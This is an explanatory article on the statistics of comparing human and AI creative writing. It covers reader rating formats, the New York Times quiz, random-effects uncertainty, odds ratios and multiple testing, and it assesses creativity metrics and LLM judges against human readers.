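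## How are readers' judgments turned into a result?

A researcher has to reduce thousands of judgments to one finding, such as "readers preferred the AI texts". That finding depends on the form of readers' answers and on whether the study has enough texts as well as enough readers. More than 86,000 people took a quiz on human and AI writing that *The New York Times* published in March 2026, but it contained only five pairs of passages.

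### Marks, yes/no questions and choices

Readers can mark each text on a scale, answer yes/no questions about it, or choose the better of two texts.

A rating scale records how much a reader liked a text, so it can show that two stories are both bad or that one is far better. But a reader who has given a good story 5 out of 5 can't give a better one a higher mark, which makes the best texts look more alike than they are. Readers' standards also drift, perhaps because readers get tired or keep meeting the same clichés. If everyone reads the human stories first, this drift will look like a difference between the writers. Shuffling the order separately for each reader spreads the drift across the human and AI stories.

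A yes/no question records only whether a text passes a threshold. An ending that just about works and an excellent one would both get a yes for "Does the ending feel earned?" In the *New Yorker* study, the human stories got a yes at least 92 per cent of the time on seven of the 14 questions, so a model that wrote better than the magazine's authors could hardly have scored higher on those seven.

When readers choose between two texts, it doesn't matter whether a reader is harsh or generous, because the same person judges both at about the same time. Readers may still favour the passage on the left or the one they read first, so in the MFA contest Chakrabarty and colleagues randomised the order and the sides for each comparison. They also required a written reason for each choice and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. That limit is lenient, since reading two 450-word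 passages that fast would mean reading 1,800 words a minute.

Choices also don't show how strongly readers prefer one text to the other. Suppose six readers would give the AI story one point more than the human story, and four would give the human story three points more than the AI one. The AI story wins 60 per cent of the choices, but the human story's average mark is 0.6 points higher. Choices don't show whether readers liked either text. The blogger Ludditus, in *I might not be human, after all*, chose the AI passage in all five of the newspaper's pairs, but found both sides "artificial and pretentious".

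### Several scores, one opinion

In many studies, readers give each story separate marks for originality, surprise and effectiveness. Readers who like a story tend to give it higher marks on all three, which psychologists call the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible.

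In the 2024 study of five-sentence stories, the two students' four quality scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.89. If every pair of k scores has the same correlation r, the share of all their variation that a single combined score can capture is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

When four scores all correlate with one another at 0.86, a single component explains 90 per cent of their variance, so scoring the qualities separately adds little. If a model leads on all four, the researchers have probably counted one advantage four times.

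A high correlation can also be real, because a writer who is good at one thing is often good at others. Researchers can check by comparing marks from different readers. Suppose one reader's marks for originality and effectiveness correlate at 0.86. Two readers' marks for the same quality correlate at 0.50, and one reader's originality marks correlate with another's effectiveness marks at 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.50 gives 0.5, an estimate of how closely the two qualities go together in the stories. The rest of the 0.86 would come from each reader's general opinion of each story.

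Readers can judge two traits separately when the questions are different enough, as with style and quality in the MFA contest. They chose the fine-tuned model's imitation of Tony Tulathimutte 18 per cent of the time for style and 56 per cent for quality. For its imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, the figures were 94 and 49 per cent.

### The *New York Times* quiz

Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published the quiz on 9 March 2026, according to the political scientist John Tures (*Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*). Each of its five pairs set a short passage by a well-known author against one by Claude Opus 4.5. Readers had to choose the passage they liked best, regardless of how it was written. The newspaper said it had asked the AI to pick a piece of strong writing and then craft "its own version using its own voice" (quoted in Leddy 2026, *AI or Humans?*).

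Across all five pairs, readers preferred the AI passages 54 per cent of the time. Two people who took the quiz recorded the percentages they saw for each pair, and their figures differ. One set comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, which also reproduces the passages. The other comes from the blog Ludditus, and the table is based on the assumption that Ludditus lists its figures in the quiz's order.

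| Human passage from | Words, human / AI | AI share, LessWrong post | AI share, Ludditus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blood Meridian* (Cormac McCarthy) | 50 / 58 | 50% | 66% |
| *A Wizard of Earthsea* (Ursula Le Guin) | 67 / 74 | 49% | 54% |
| *The Demon-Haunted World* (Carl Sagan) | 55 / 65 | 65% | 69% |
| *Wolf Hall* (Hilary Mantel) | 56 / 69 | 44% | 51% |
| "The Fish" (Elizabeth Bishop) | 55 / 69 | 48% | 48% |
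| **Average** | **57 / 67** | **51%** | **58%** |

The two writers probably took the quiz at different times and saw running totals. If thousands of people had already answered, chance could not explain a 16-point difference on the McCarthy pair. The kind of person taking the quiz may have changed as it spread.

The AI passage was longer in every pair, by 18 per cent on average. It was also self-contained, while the human passage was an extract from a longer work. For example, McCarthy's passage is part of a speech by a character the reader hasn't met, and Claude's is a tiny story about a boy, his grandfather and a ruined church. FlowingData, a website about statistics and data graphics, points out that passages this short don't require sustained coherence, and predicts that longer ones would favour human writers for now. Tures similarly asks whether a model could sustain this quality over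 an entire novel, which the quiz didn't test.

The choice of human passages was another weakness. Leddy objects that Claude selected them, that not all are especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one at once. The LessWrong post, whose author preferred the human writing in every pair, calls the Sagan extract the least impressive of the five, and it was also the human passage that did worst. With one pair per genre, we can't tell whether readers prefer AI science writing or just didn't like this extract.

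Readers also knew that one passage in each pair was by an AI. In *AI and beauty*, the English teacher Jane Wageman says she liked Claude's church story better than the McCarthy passage, felt almost sure which was which, and clicked on McCarthy anyway. She spent the rest of the quiz trying to spot the AI. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, suspects that many people decide from the style which passage is human, often mistakenly, and then prefer it. Such mistakes would raise the AI's share of the choices, while readers like Wageman lower it, and the quiz results don't show which effect was larger. Guessing probably doesn't fully explain the AI's share. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, readers who saw no labels and no mention of AI still chose GPT-4's passages 55 per cent of the time, though their task was to pick the passage that matched a named style.

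Read also notes that the quiz resembles a stage in training chatbots. Developers show people two responses and ask which is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot to score highly with the second model. A chatbot that wins a short side-by-side comparison has therefore done well at something close to what it was trained to do. Readers' preferences may still be sincere but may not carry over to other kinds of reading.

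A single person's score on the quiz means very little. Someone clicking at random has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the AI passage all five times, so about 2,700 of 86,000 random clickers would get Ludditus's result.

### Why more readers don't help

If the 86,000 readers were a random sample, the margin of error on the 54 per cent would be only about 0.3 points. But that margin applies only to how popular these five AI passages are against these five human ones. Most people want to know whether readers prefer Claude's passages to published ones in general, and the quiz has only five observations on that question.

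Suppose the AI's share in the five pairs was 70, 62, 54, 46 and 38 per cent. These invented figures also average 54. To find the range that the data support across pairs:

1. Measure the spread of the five figures. Their standard deviation is 12.6 points.
2. Divide by the square root of the number of pairs, which gives 5.7 points.
3. Multiply by 2.78, the standard multiplier for a 95 per cent range from five observations, which gives 15.7.
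4. Subtract this from the average and add it to the average. The range is 38 to 70 per cent.

A different five pairs could easily have produced a clear win for the human authors. More readers would make each of the five figures more precise but wouldn't reduce the differences between them. The same calculation gives a range of 41 to 61 per cent for the real figures in the LessWrong post and 46 to 69 per cent for those in Ludditus, both of which include an even split.

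To allow for both sources of variation, statisticians use a model with crossed random effects:

tendency to choose AI = overall average + reader's leaning + pair's pull

A reader's leaning is how much more often than average that person picks AI passages. A pair's pull is how much more often than average readers pick the AI passage in that pair. Calling both of them random means treating the readers and the pairs as samples from larger populations. The model estimates how widely each varies and uses both estimates to work out the uncertainty of the overall average. For yes/no choices, statisticians usually add these terms on a scale of log-odds, but the idea is the same. In percentage points, the uncertainty is roughly:

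(typical error)² = pair variance / number of pairs + reader variance / number of readers + leftover variance / number of choices

In the invented example, the pair variance is 160 (12.6 squared). If readers' leanings also have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reader variance is 225, which leaves about 2,100 for chance. Four possible designs compare as follows if each reader judges five pairs.

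| Readers | Pairs in the study | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6.2 points |
| 86,000 | 5 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 50 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.0 points |

A study with 100 readers and 50 pairs of texts gives a more precise answer than one with 86,000 readers and five pairs. The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 that language researchers often overlooked this and treated the particular words in an experiment as if they were the whole language. The label experiment has the same weakness because it used only six stories.

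Random effects can't make up for badly chosen texts. Five pairs provide little information about how much pairs vary, and pairs picked by an editor or an AI aren't a random sample of any larger set of texts.

The MFA contest has more texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the fine-tuned model's share of the quality choices for each of 30 authors. Each share combines 63 lay choices and nine expert ones. The shares average 68 per cent, and the same calculation across authors gives a range of 64 to 73 per cent. The published range for lay readers alone, which allows only for differences between readers, is 68 to 72 per cent. Allowing for differences between authors makes the range more than twice as wide, but the AI's lead is still clear. The published figures for each author don't separate the experts' choices, so the same check isn't possible for experts alone.

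### What an odds ratio of 8.16 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3. When the odds ratio was 8.16 in favour of the AI, experts chose its passages less than three times as often as the human ones, though many readers would take the figure to mean about eight times as often.

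The difference comes from how the researchers arranged the data. Each choice gave them two rows, one for the AI passage and one for the human passage, and each row recorded whether the reader picked that passage. The odds ratio compares the two kinds of row. On style, experts picked the fine-tuned model's passage 200 times out of 270 and the human passage 70 times:

- odds of choosing the AI passage = 200 / 70 = 2.86
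- odds of choosing the human passage = 70 / 200 = 0.35
- odds ratio = 2.86 / 0.35 = 8.16

Because the second figure is 1 divided by the first, the odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. To recover the AI's share of choices, take the square root and divide it by itself plus one:

share = √OR / (1 + √OR)

| Fine-tuned model | Odds ratio | Share if misread as ordinary odds | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
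| Experts, quality | 1.87 | 65% | 58% |
| Experts, style | 8.16 | 89% | 74% |
| Lay readers, quality | 5.42 | 84% | 70% |
| Lay readers, style | 16.65 | 94% | 80% |

The actual shares match the probabilities the researchers report separately. The two-row arrangement is legitimate, and grouping the rows by reader keeps the analysis from counting each choice as two independent pieces of evidence. But the paper's phrase "8-fold preference for AI" is easy to misunderstand. For the prompted models, the shortcut is only approximate because the researchers averaged three models before comparing them with the human writers.

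### Showing that two groups match

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A study with too few readers can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't by itself show that the model matched the human writers.

To show that readers like human and AI writing about equally, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance what range of results would count as no meaningful difference, such as readers choosing the AI text in 45 to 55 per cent of comparisons. They then test whether the AI share is above 45 per cent and whether it is below 55 per cent. If both tests succeed, the two groups are equivalent within that margin. In practice, researchers check that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the share lies inside the margin.

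The experts' choices on quality are not enough to tell whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the MFA writers differed or were about equal. The range for Claude's share of the choices, 33 to 54 per cent, includes both an even split and a two-to-one preference for the human writers.

Lay readers' judgments of how well the prompted models imitated an author's style are more informative. The odds ratio was 1.06, which was not significant, and the paper describes the models as "at parity" with the human writers. This converts to an average share of 51 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 49 to 52, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points. However, the average combines three models. Lay readers chose Claude's passages 54 per cent of the time (range 51 to 57) and Gemini's 45 per cent (42 to 49), and these opposite preferences mostly cancelled out.

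Showing equivalence takes a lot of evidence. If readers really are evenly split, a study needs about 860 independent choices to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the split is within five points of even. If pairs vary as much as in the invented quiz, it also needs at least 55 pairs, however many readers take part. In a very large sample, a difference can be statistically significant but too small for most people to care about. With 86,000 readers, for example, a share of 51 per cent would be significantly different from 50.

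### Eleven tests at once

Researchers who test many qualities are likely to find a difference on at least one by luck. Tutone and colleagues compared human and model stories on 11 qualities. If no real differences existed and the 11 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. The halo effect reduces this risk, because scores that move together give fewer separate chances for a false positive. If all 11 scores were identical, the chance would be 5 per cent.

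The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so each of 11 results would need a p-value below 0.0045. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one found. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. If the three smallest are 0.003, 0.012 and 0.020, all three would count as significant without a correction, but only the first does under Holm's method, because 0.012 is larger than 0.005.

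Chakrabarty and colleagues ran eight main tests but applied Holm's method only across the two groups of readers within each comparison. The weakest of their significant results, the experts' preference for the fine-tuned model on quality, has a p-value of 0.010. It would still be significant if they had applied Holm's method to all eight tests together, because the threshold for it would be 0.025.

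Corrections for multiple tests work only if researchers count every test they ran, including those they left out of the paper. Researchers can also analyse the same answers in several ways, for example by counting individual choices or majority votes, or by keeping or dropping the fastest readers, and then report the most striking result. Preregistration limits this by having researchers post a dated plan on a public site before they collect data. The plan states their hypotheses, main measure, exclusion rules and planned analysis, so readers of the paper can check whether the researchers followed it.

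Chakrabarty and colleagues planned their analysis in advance and list their deviations from the plan in the paper's supplement. But researchers can also commit themselves to a weak analysis in a plan, as these did by choosing to average over the three prompted models. A good plan for comparing human and AI writing would also state how many texts each side will contribute, how the researchers will choose them, and how small a difference will count as a match.

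## Can software score creativity?

Reading is the expensive part of these experiments, so researchers often use a text metric or an LLM judge in place of some human readers. These tools are useful only if their scores agree with readers' scores, and most of the evidence on stories suggests that they don't agree well.

### Unlikely words and borrowed phrases

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For each token, the program looks up the probability that the model gave it, based on everything before it. If a text has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

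perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose the model gave the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The product is 1/512, and the fourth root of 512 is about 4.8. On average, the words were as hard to predict as if each had been drawn from about 4.8 equally likely words.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Researchers use it as a stand-in for surprise because less obvious words raise the score, but spelling mistakes raise it too. If a typo in a four-word sentence cut the last word's probability from 1/8 to 1/1,000, the perplexity could rise from 4.8 to 15.9. The score also depends on the model, so researchers can't compare scores from different models.

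Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed a measure of originality called the Creativity Index. It rests on how much of a text someone could piece together from phrases already on the web:

uniqueness at length L = share of the text's words that are not in any run of L or more words found on the web

Creativity Index = uniqueness at 5 + uniqueness at 6 + … + uniqueness at 12

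If a 20-word passage shares one run of eight words with a website, those eight words count as borrowed when the minimum match length is 5 to 8 words, so uniqueness is 12/20, or 0.6. When the minimum is 9 to 12 words, nothing matches and uniqueness is 1. The index is the sum over all eight lengths, 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 = 6.4, out of a possible 8.

Lu and colleagues searched about 900 million web documents for matches to texts by humans and by ChatGPT and other models of its time. The human texts scored 52 per cent higher than the models' texts for novels, 31 per cent for poems and 115 per cent for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no clear difference to its score.

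If a text is itself on the web, every word matches and its index is zero. Lu and colleagues therefore removed documents that copied or quoted a human text from the comparison before scoring it. Without this step, famous authors would appear to have no originality.

The index can also miss copying. Vinchon, Gironnay and Lubart (2024), in *GenAI Creativity in Narrative Tasks*, collected 200 stories from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one of them, a girl called Alice follows a white rabbit and meets a smoking caterpillar and a wicked Queen of Hearts. The human judges recognised this and similar borrowings and marked the stories down. A program looking for identical runs of words could easily miss the borrowing, because the model had retold the plot in other words. Lu and colleagues have a version that also counts close paraphrases, but it still compares short snippets, not plots.

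### Is an unusual phrase a creative one?

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of novelty against close reading. They hired 26 professional writers to read 400-word passages, half from *The New Yorker* and half written by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers marked whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The researchers then computed each expression's perplexity from word sequences in the models' own training text.

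More unusual expressions were more likely to be judged creative, with each standard deviation of extra novelty roughly doubling the odds. But about 91 per cent of judgments on the most unusual quarter of expressions were "not creative". This is partly because creative expressions were rare overall. The writers marked only 7 per cent of the highlighted expressions as novel, so any metric that flags a quarter of a text will be wrong about most of what it flags.

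A quarter of the creative expressions were less unusual than average, so the metric missed them. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story about a failing relationship. Its words are ordinary, and it works because of where it comes in the story. GPT-5 wrote of morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is very unusual, but a writer judged that it didn't fit the passage.

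Unusual expressions fitted their context as often as ordinary ones in the human passages, but in the OLMo models' passages, the more unusual an expression was, the less often it fitted. A metric that measures only novelty would therefore give those models credit for expressions that don't fit.

### Distance in meaning and repeated grammar

Other metrics use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program assigns to a word or sentence, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity, called cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Sentence diversity is:

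sentence diversity = 1 − average similarity over all pairs of sentences

If the sentence pairs in a three-sentence story have similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the diversity is 1 minus that, or 0.6. Tutone and colleagues, who used this metric, expect good stories to score in the middle, because a story that scores close to 0 repeats itself and one that scores close to 1 jumps between unrelated statements.

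Divergent semantic integration applies the same idea to words. It is the average distance in meaning (1 minus the similarity) between all pairs of words in a story. A 60-word story has 1,770 pairs. *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, the paper that introduced the measure, explains it with two stories about sending a letter. In one, somebody writes to their mother about the grandchildren and goes to the post office. In the other, a grandmother sends a digital letter to an alien species to prevent a war. The second story scores higher because it connects ideas that seldom occur together. The best version of the measure used BERT, an older Google language model that gives a word different embeddings in different contexts, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" in a robbery.

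A third group of metrics measures how repetitive a text's grammar is, regardless of the words used. "The dog chased a red ball" and "A man opened the old door" share the pattern article, noun, verb, article, adjective, noun. A program can label every word by part of speech and find recurring patterns, which researchers call syntactic templates. The template rate is the share of words that belong to at least one common pattern. Templates per token is the average number of patterns that each word belongs to, so it is higher when patterns overlap. The compression ratio is the size of the list of labels divided by its size after a program like gzip has compressed it. For example, a list that shrinks from 3,000 bytes to 500 has a ratio of 6. Repetitive lists shrink more, so a higher ratio suggests more repetitive grammar.

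*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compares three formulas, the Creativity Index, perplexity and syntactic templates, with an LLM judge that assesses the ideas in a text. The formulas can detect an odd sentence or a common pattern, but they don't measure ideas, so they can't detect a stale plot.

### Guessing how the story ends

100-Endings, a forecasting measure by Sui and colleagues, aims to score the tension in a plot by checking how hard the ending is to foresee.

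1. After each sentence, from 10 to 99 per cent of the way through the story, a model (Qwen3-32B) describes how it thinks the story will end. It does this 100 separate times. The program skips very short sentences.
2. A smaller model (Qwen3-8B) compares each prediction with the rest of the real story and answers yes or no to whether it was broadly right.
3. The score at that point is the share of "no" answers. If 85 of the 100 predictions fail, it is 0.85.
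4. The story's score is the average over all these points.

The researchers applied it to the *New Yorker* stories, two collections of amateur stories and the stories by ten leading models. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 mark stories from all four groups using EQ-Bench's 22-criterion scoring guide.

| Stories | LLM judge, out of 100 | Share of wrong guesses | Wrong guesses in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
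| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Amateurs, curated collection | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| Amateurs, story website | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 |

The judge ranked the models first, but the forecasting measure ranked them last. Sui and colleagues side with the forecasting measure because they find it implausible that a model's single draft could be better than fiction that professionals revised for months and editors selected. But the reader studies they cite in support mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024, while some of these stories are by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would also be circular to trust the measure because it ranks the magazine's stories first and then cite that ranking as evidence that they are better.

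The evidence from readers is limited. Five annotators rated how well six model-written stories kept up tension, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the forecasting score. With only six stories, a random ordering would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. The evidence for the yes-or-no verdicts is stronger. The small model matched the majority of three annotators on 68.3 per cent of 600 predicted endings, while any two annotators agreed with each other on 70.5 per cent.

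Another worry is that the forecaster, Qwen, is itself a language model. A story by another model may develop much as Qwen's own would have, making it easy for Qwen to predict even if a human reader found it gripping. The size of this effect is unknown. Qwen's training data may have included some of the *New Yorker* stories, but that would make their endings easier to predict, so it can't explain the magazine's lead.

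A story's score can also be high or low for reasons unrelated to quality. Of two stories from the magazine, "Poor Girl" by Ludmilla Petrushevskaya scored 0.925 and "The Fellow" by Joy Williams scored 0.403. A story whose ending had nothing to do with its beginning would score close to 1. Sui and colleagues accept this and recommend using the measure alongside others.

They also showed that a model can raise its score by planning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed the structure of a published story and then wrote a detailed plan of what to reveal and when, its average score rose from 0.606 to 0.749, close to the magazine's average. No readers compared the planned stories with the unplanned ones, so it isn't clear whether planning also made the stories better.

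### Two hundred stories, scored by people and by software

Tutone and colleagues compared most of these metrics, and an LLM judge, with readers' ratings of the same 200 stories. The 100 human stories were the ones from the Reddit writing forum. The recent models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 wrote 20 stories each. The raters were 115 people, 105 of them native Italian speakers, who each scored as many stories as they liked on 11 qualities from 1 to 5. They produced 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story.

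The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had written none of the stories. The researchers had it score each quality in a fresh conversation to prevent a halo effect, and they repeated the process three times. They did not tell the readers or the judge who had written each story.

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
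| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
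| **Creativity** | **3.16** | **3.27** | **4.90** | **5.00** |

Readers saw little difference between the two groups, and the gap in creativity had a p-value of 0.57. Only authenticity (p = 0.025) and elaboration (p = 0.005) fell below the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither is significant after Holm's correction for 11 tests, though elaboration only just misses the cut-off of 0.0045.

The metrics were poor predictors of readers' ratings. The Creativity Index had a rank correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity scores and never exceeded 0.11 for any other quality. Higher perplexity tended to go with slightly lower ratings, especially for effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21). More varied sentences also went with lower ratings. The highest correlation was 0.29, between the grammar compression ratio and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues suggest this is because descriptive writing uses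 parallel sentences. Length is a simpler explanation, since longer texts usually compress better and readers tend to find them more detailed.

The judge did little better. Its ratings of human stories correlated weakly with readers' ratings, with rank correlations of 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and, at the highest, 0.31 for elaboration. For model stories, the correlation for creativity is undefined because the judge gave all 100 stories the maximum score of 5.00. Its average was also 5.00 for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality and value, so these scores can't be used to tell which of the five models wrote best or whether any of the stories was dull.

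Tutone and colleagues describe the judge as strongly biased towards model stories, but the size of the bias depends on the quality being scored. On creativity, the judge put the model stories ahead by 0.10 points, close to the readers' margin of 0.11. Only the judge's margin was statistically significant, because the judge's marks hardly varied. Over all 11 qualities, the judge's average margin was 0.40 points and the readers' was 0.14. The real bias could be larger, because a judge that has already given 5 out of 5 cannot show a stronger preference.

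### Why did an older metric do better?

In 2022, *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)* reported that its metric correlated at about 0.45 to 0.50 with creativity ratings of 202 short stories, whether the raters were students, teachers or published writers. (The paper's summary table lists 0.43 for the experts.) Tutone and colleagues didn't test that metric, but their result for a similar one, sentence diversity, went in the opposite direction. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

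Mixing human and model stories isn't the main reason the metrics don't match readers' scores. All the 2022 stories were by people, and if a metric works on human writing but not on model writing, combining the two could hide the relationship. But Tutone and colleagues also looked at each group separately. Among the human stories, both the Creativity Index and sentence diversity had little or no correlation with readers' scores. Among the model stories, only sentence diversity had a correlation stronger than 0.2 in either direction, and it was negative, so stories with higher diversity tended to get lower ratings.

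The prompts are a better explanation. In the 2022 research, everyone in a group usually answered the same prompt, so the correlation reflected what different writers did with one task. In the 2026 study, people answered one set of 100 prompts and models answered another, and each story within a set had its own prompt. A story about a talking sword and a story about a divorce will differ in perplexity and in distance between words regardless of the writers' skill. Readers may also like one premise more than the other. These differences add noise to the correlations, and using separate sets could also have biased the readers' comparison of human and model stories. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people and models the same 20 prompts and calculating the correlations within each prompt.

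Some human stories may also have been in the web collection that Tutone and colleagues used for the Creativity Index. The stories came from a public forum, and the researchers describe no step for removing copies from the collection. A story that was in the collection would get an index of zero however original it was. This could distort the index for the human stories and any comparison of the two groups, but it can't explain the weak correlations among the model stories, which were too new to be in the collection. For the model stories, the index may instead be too high, because the collection is several years old and doesn't include more recent text that the models may have borrowed from.

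Story length also matters. The 2022 metric worked best on very short stories.

| Task | Average words | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Use the words stamp, letter and send | 60 | 0.77 |
| Same words, another group of writers | 74 | 0.61 |
| Story with a given title ("Frame") | 158 | 0.49 |
| Story about a character with a superpower | 443 | 0.35 |
| Same superpower task, another group | 476 | 0.09 |

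The researchers cut stories into pieces to check whether length distorts the metric itself. For stories of up to 200 words, they found that scores were stable after 30 to 50 words. They think longer stories give raters more to judge, such as characters and voice, so connecting distant ideas matters less. The model-written stories in Tutone and colleagues' study were 200 to 500 words long, and the older metric had already started to weaken at that length. Length isn't the only factor, since some prompts with answers of about 45 words gave correlations below 0.40.

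In the experiment that produced the figure of 0.77, word count and five simple measures of vocabulary and readability together accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in creativity ratings. Adding the new metric raised this to 66 per cent. Undergraduates who wrote more got higher ratings, and a program can count words without any theory of creativity. The researchers also chose which layers of BERT to use partly by checking which agreed best with human ratings, so the metric could perform a little worse on new stories.

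Noisy ratings could explain some of the remaining difference. The 202 stories had ten expert raters and 108 novices, while the 2026 stories had about two readers each. If two readers' marks for the same story correlated at 0.2, a metric with a true correlation of 0.45 would have a measured correlation of only about 0.27 with the average of 2.2 readers' marks. The Creativity Index's correlation was 0.07, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 for 200 stories. The top of that range is about 0.21, so even this much noise wouldn't explain the whole difference by itself.

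### How LLM judges go wrong

The ceiling effect in Tutone and colleagues' results came partly from their instructions. The scale had five whole numbers, and 5 meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality. Nearly any competent story shows clear evidence of fluency. The judge also had to rate "usefulness", defined as whether the story was consistent with the original request, without seeing the premise. Asking the judge to pick the better of two stories would remove the ceiling effect, though not necessarily the bias.

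The preference for model prose turns up with different judges and different stories. In the 2024 study of five-sentence stories, the three LLM judges rated the models' stories 1.85 points out of five higher than the human stories, although the two graduate students preferred the human ones. Researchers often call this self-preference, but judges also favor other companies' models. Llama was judging only such models, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave its highest marks in Sui and colleagues' comparison to GPT-5.2. The judges seem to respond to something that many models' writing shares, and predictability may be part of it. Tutone and colleagues found that Llama gave lower marks, especially for originality and novelty, to stories that were harder for it to predict, as measured by its own perplexity.

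LLM judges can also favour one model over another far more strongly than people do. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) paired stories by models trained to reason before they answer with stories by older or simpler models. Seven students compared 60 pairs, and an ensemble of LLM judges scored the same stories.

| Comparison | Students' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
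|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, automatic reasoning | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, high reasoning | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| **All 60 pairs** | **55.2%** | **98.3%** |

The students' column shows shares of individual votes, while the judge's shows shares of pairs in which one combined score was higher. Combining opinions usually makes a lead look larger, which accounts for some of the gap between the columns. But it can't explain the DeepSeek result, where the students slightly preferred the older model and the judge preferred the newer one in 19 of 20 pairs.

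The students barely agreed with one another (0.07, where 0 is chance), so their judgments can't show that the judge was wrong. The problem is that it was nearly unanimous about stories that divided readers. The judge tended to give higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. Sentence length can't fully explain the marks, though, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of nearly the same length.

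The researchers had tested this judge beforehand on an earlier dataset of stories by people and by models from around 2023, and its scores had a correlation of 0.644 with the average human rating. Those stories varied widely in quality, so telling the good from the bad was fairly easy. A judge that does well on them can still fail to tell which of two competent stories is better.

A model that compares two stories may also favour whichever comes first or last. Suppose a judge picks the first story 60 per cent of the time when two stories are equally good. If the human story always comes first, it will win 60 per cent of these comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders corrects this, because the human story wins 60 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, which averages to 50. Scoring stories separately avoids this bias but brings back the ceiling effect.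 False author labels can also shift a judge's choice, as the experiment with *Exercises in Style* showed.

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, judged pairs in both orders when they ranked models and human stories. The human stories came third, with an Elo rating of 1464, behind GPT-5.4 (1574) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1468). In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 would therefore beat the human stories in about 65 per cent of contests, while Claude's lead is negligible. Judging both orders rules out position as an explanation for the ranking, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards model prose.

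In the same research, Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model on marks that Gemini 3 Flash gave its stories at every step. The stories became overwrought, so the researchers added a penalty for purple prose. They also had to correct for inflated marks on very short stories, which had less room for faults. The finished model, POLARIS-9B, came fourth in the ranking, which the same Gemini model judged. It scored 134 points above the larger Qwen3.5-27B, which implies that it would win about 68 per cent of comparisons between the two. In a blind test, human readers clearly preferred POLARIS-9B to the model it started from, but found it only about as good as Qwen3.5-27B. The training improved the stories, but Gemini's ranking probably overstated the gain.

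### When an LLM judge is good enough

One argument for LLM judges is that they cost less than human readers. Rajendhran and colleagues paid about $60 to have Gemini mark every story during a full training run. That would buy an hour or two of reading at the rates researchers pay trained readers. LLM judges also don't get tired as they mark more stories.

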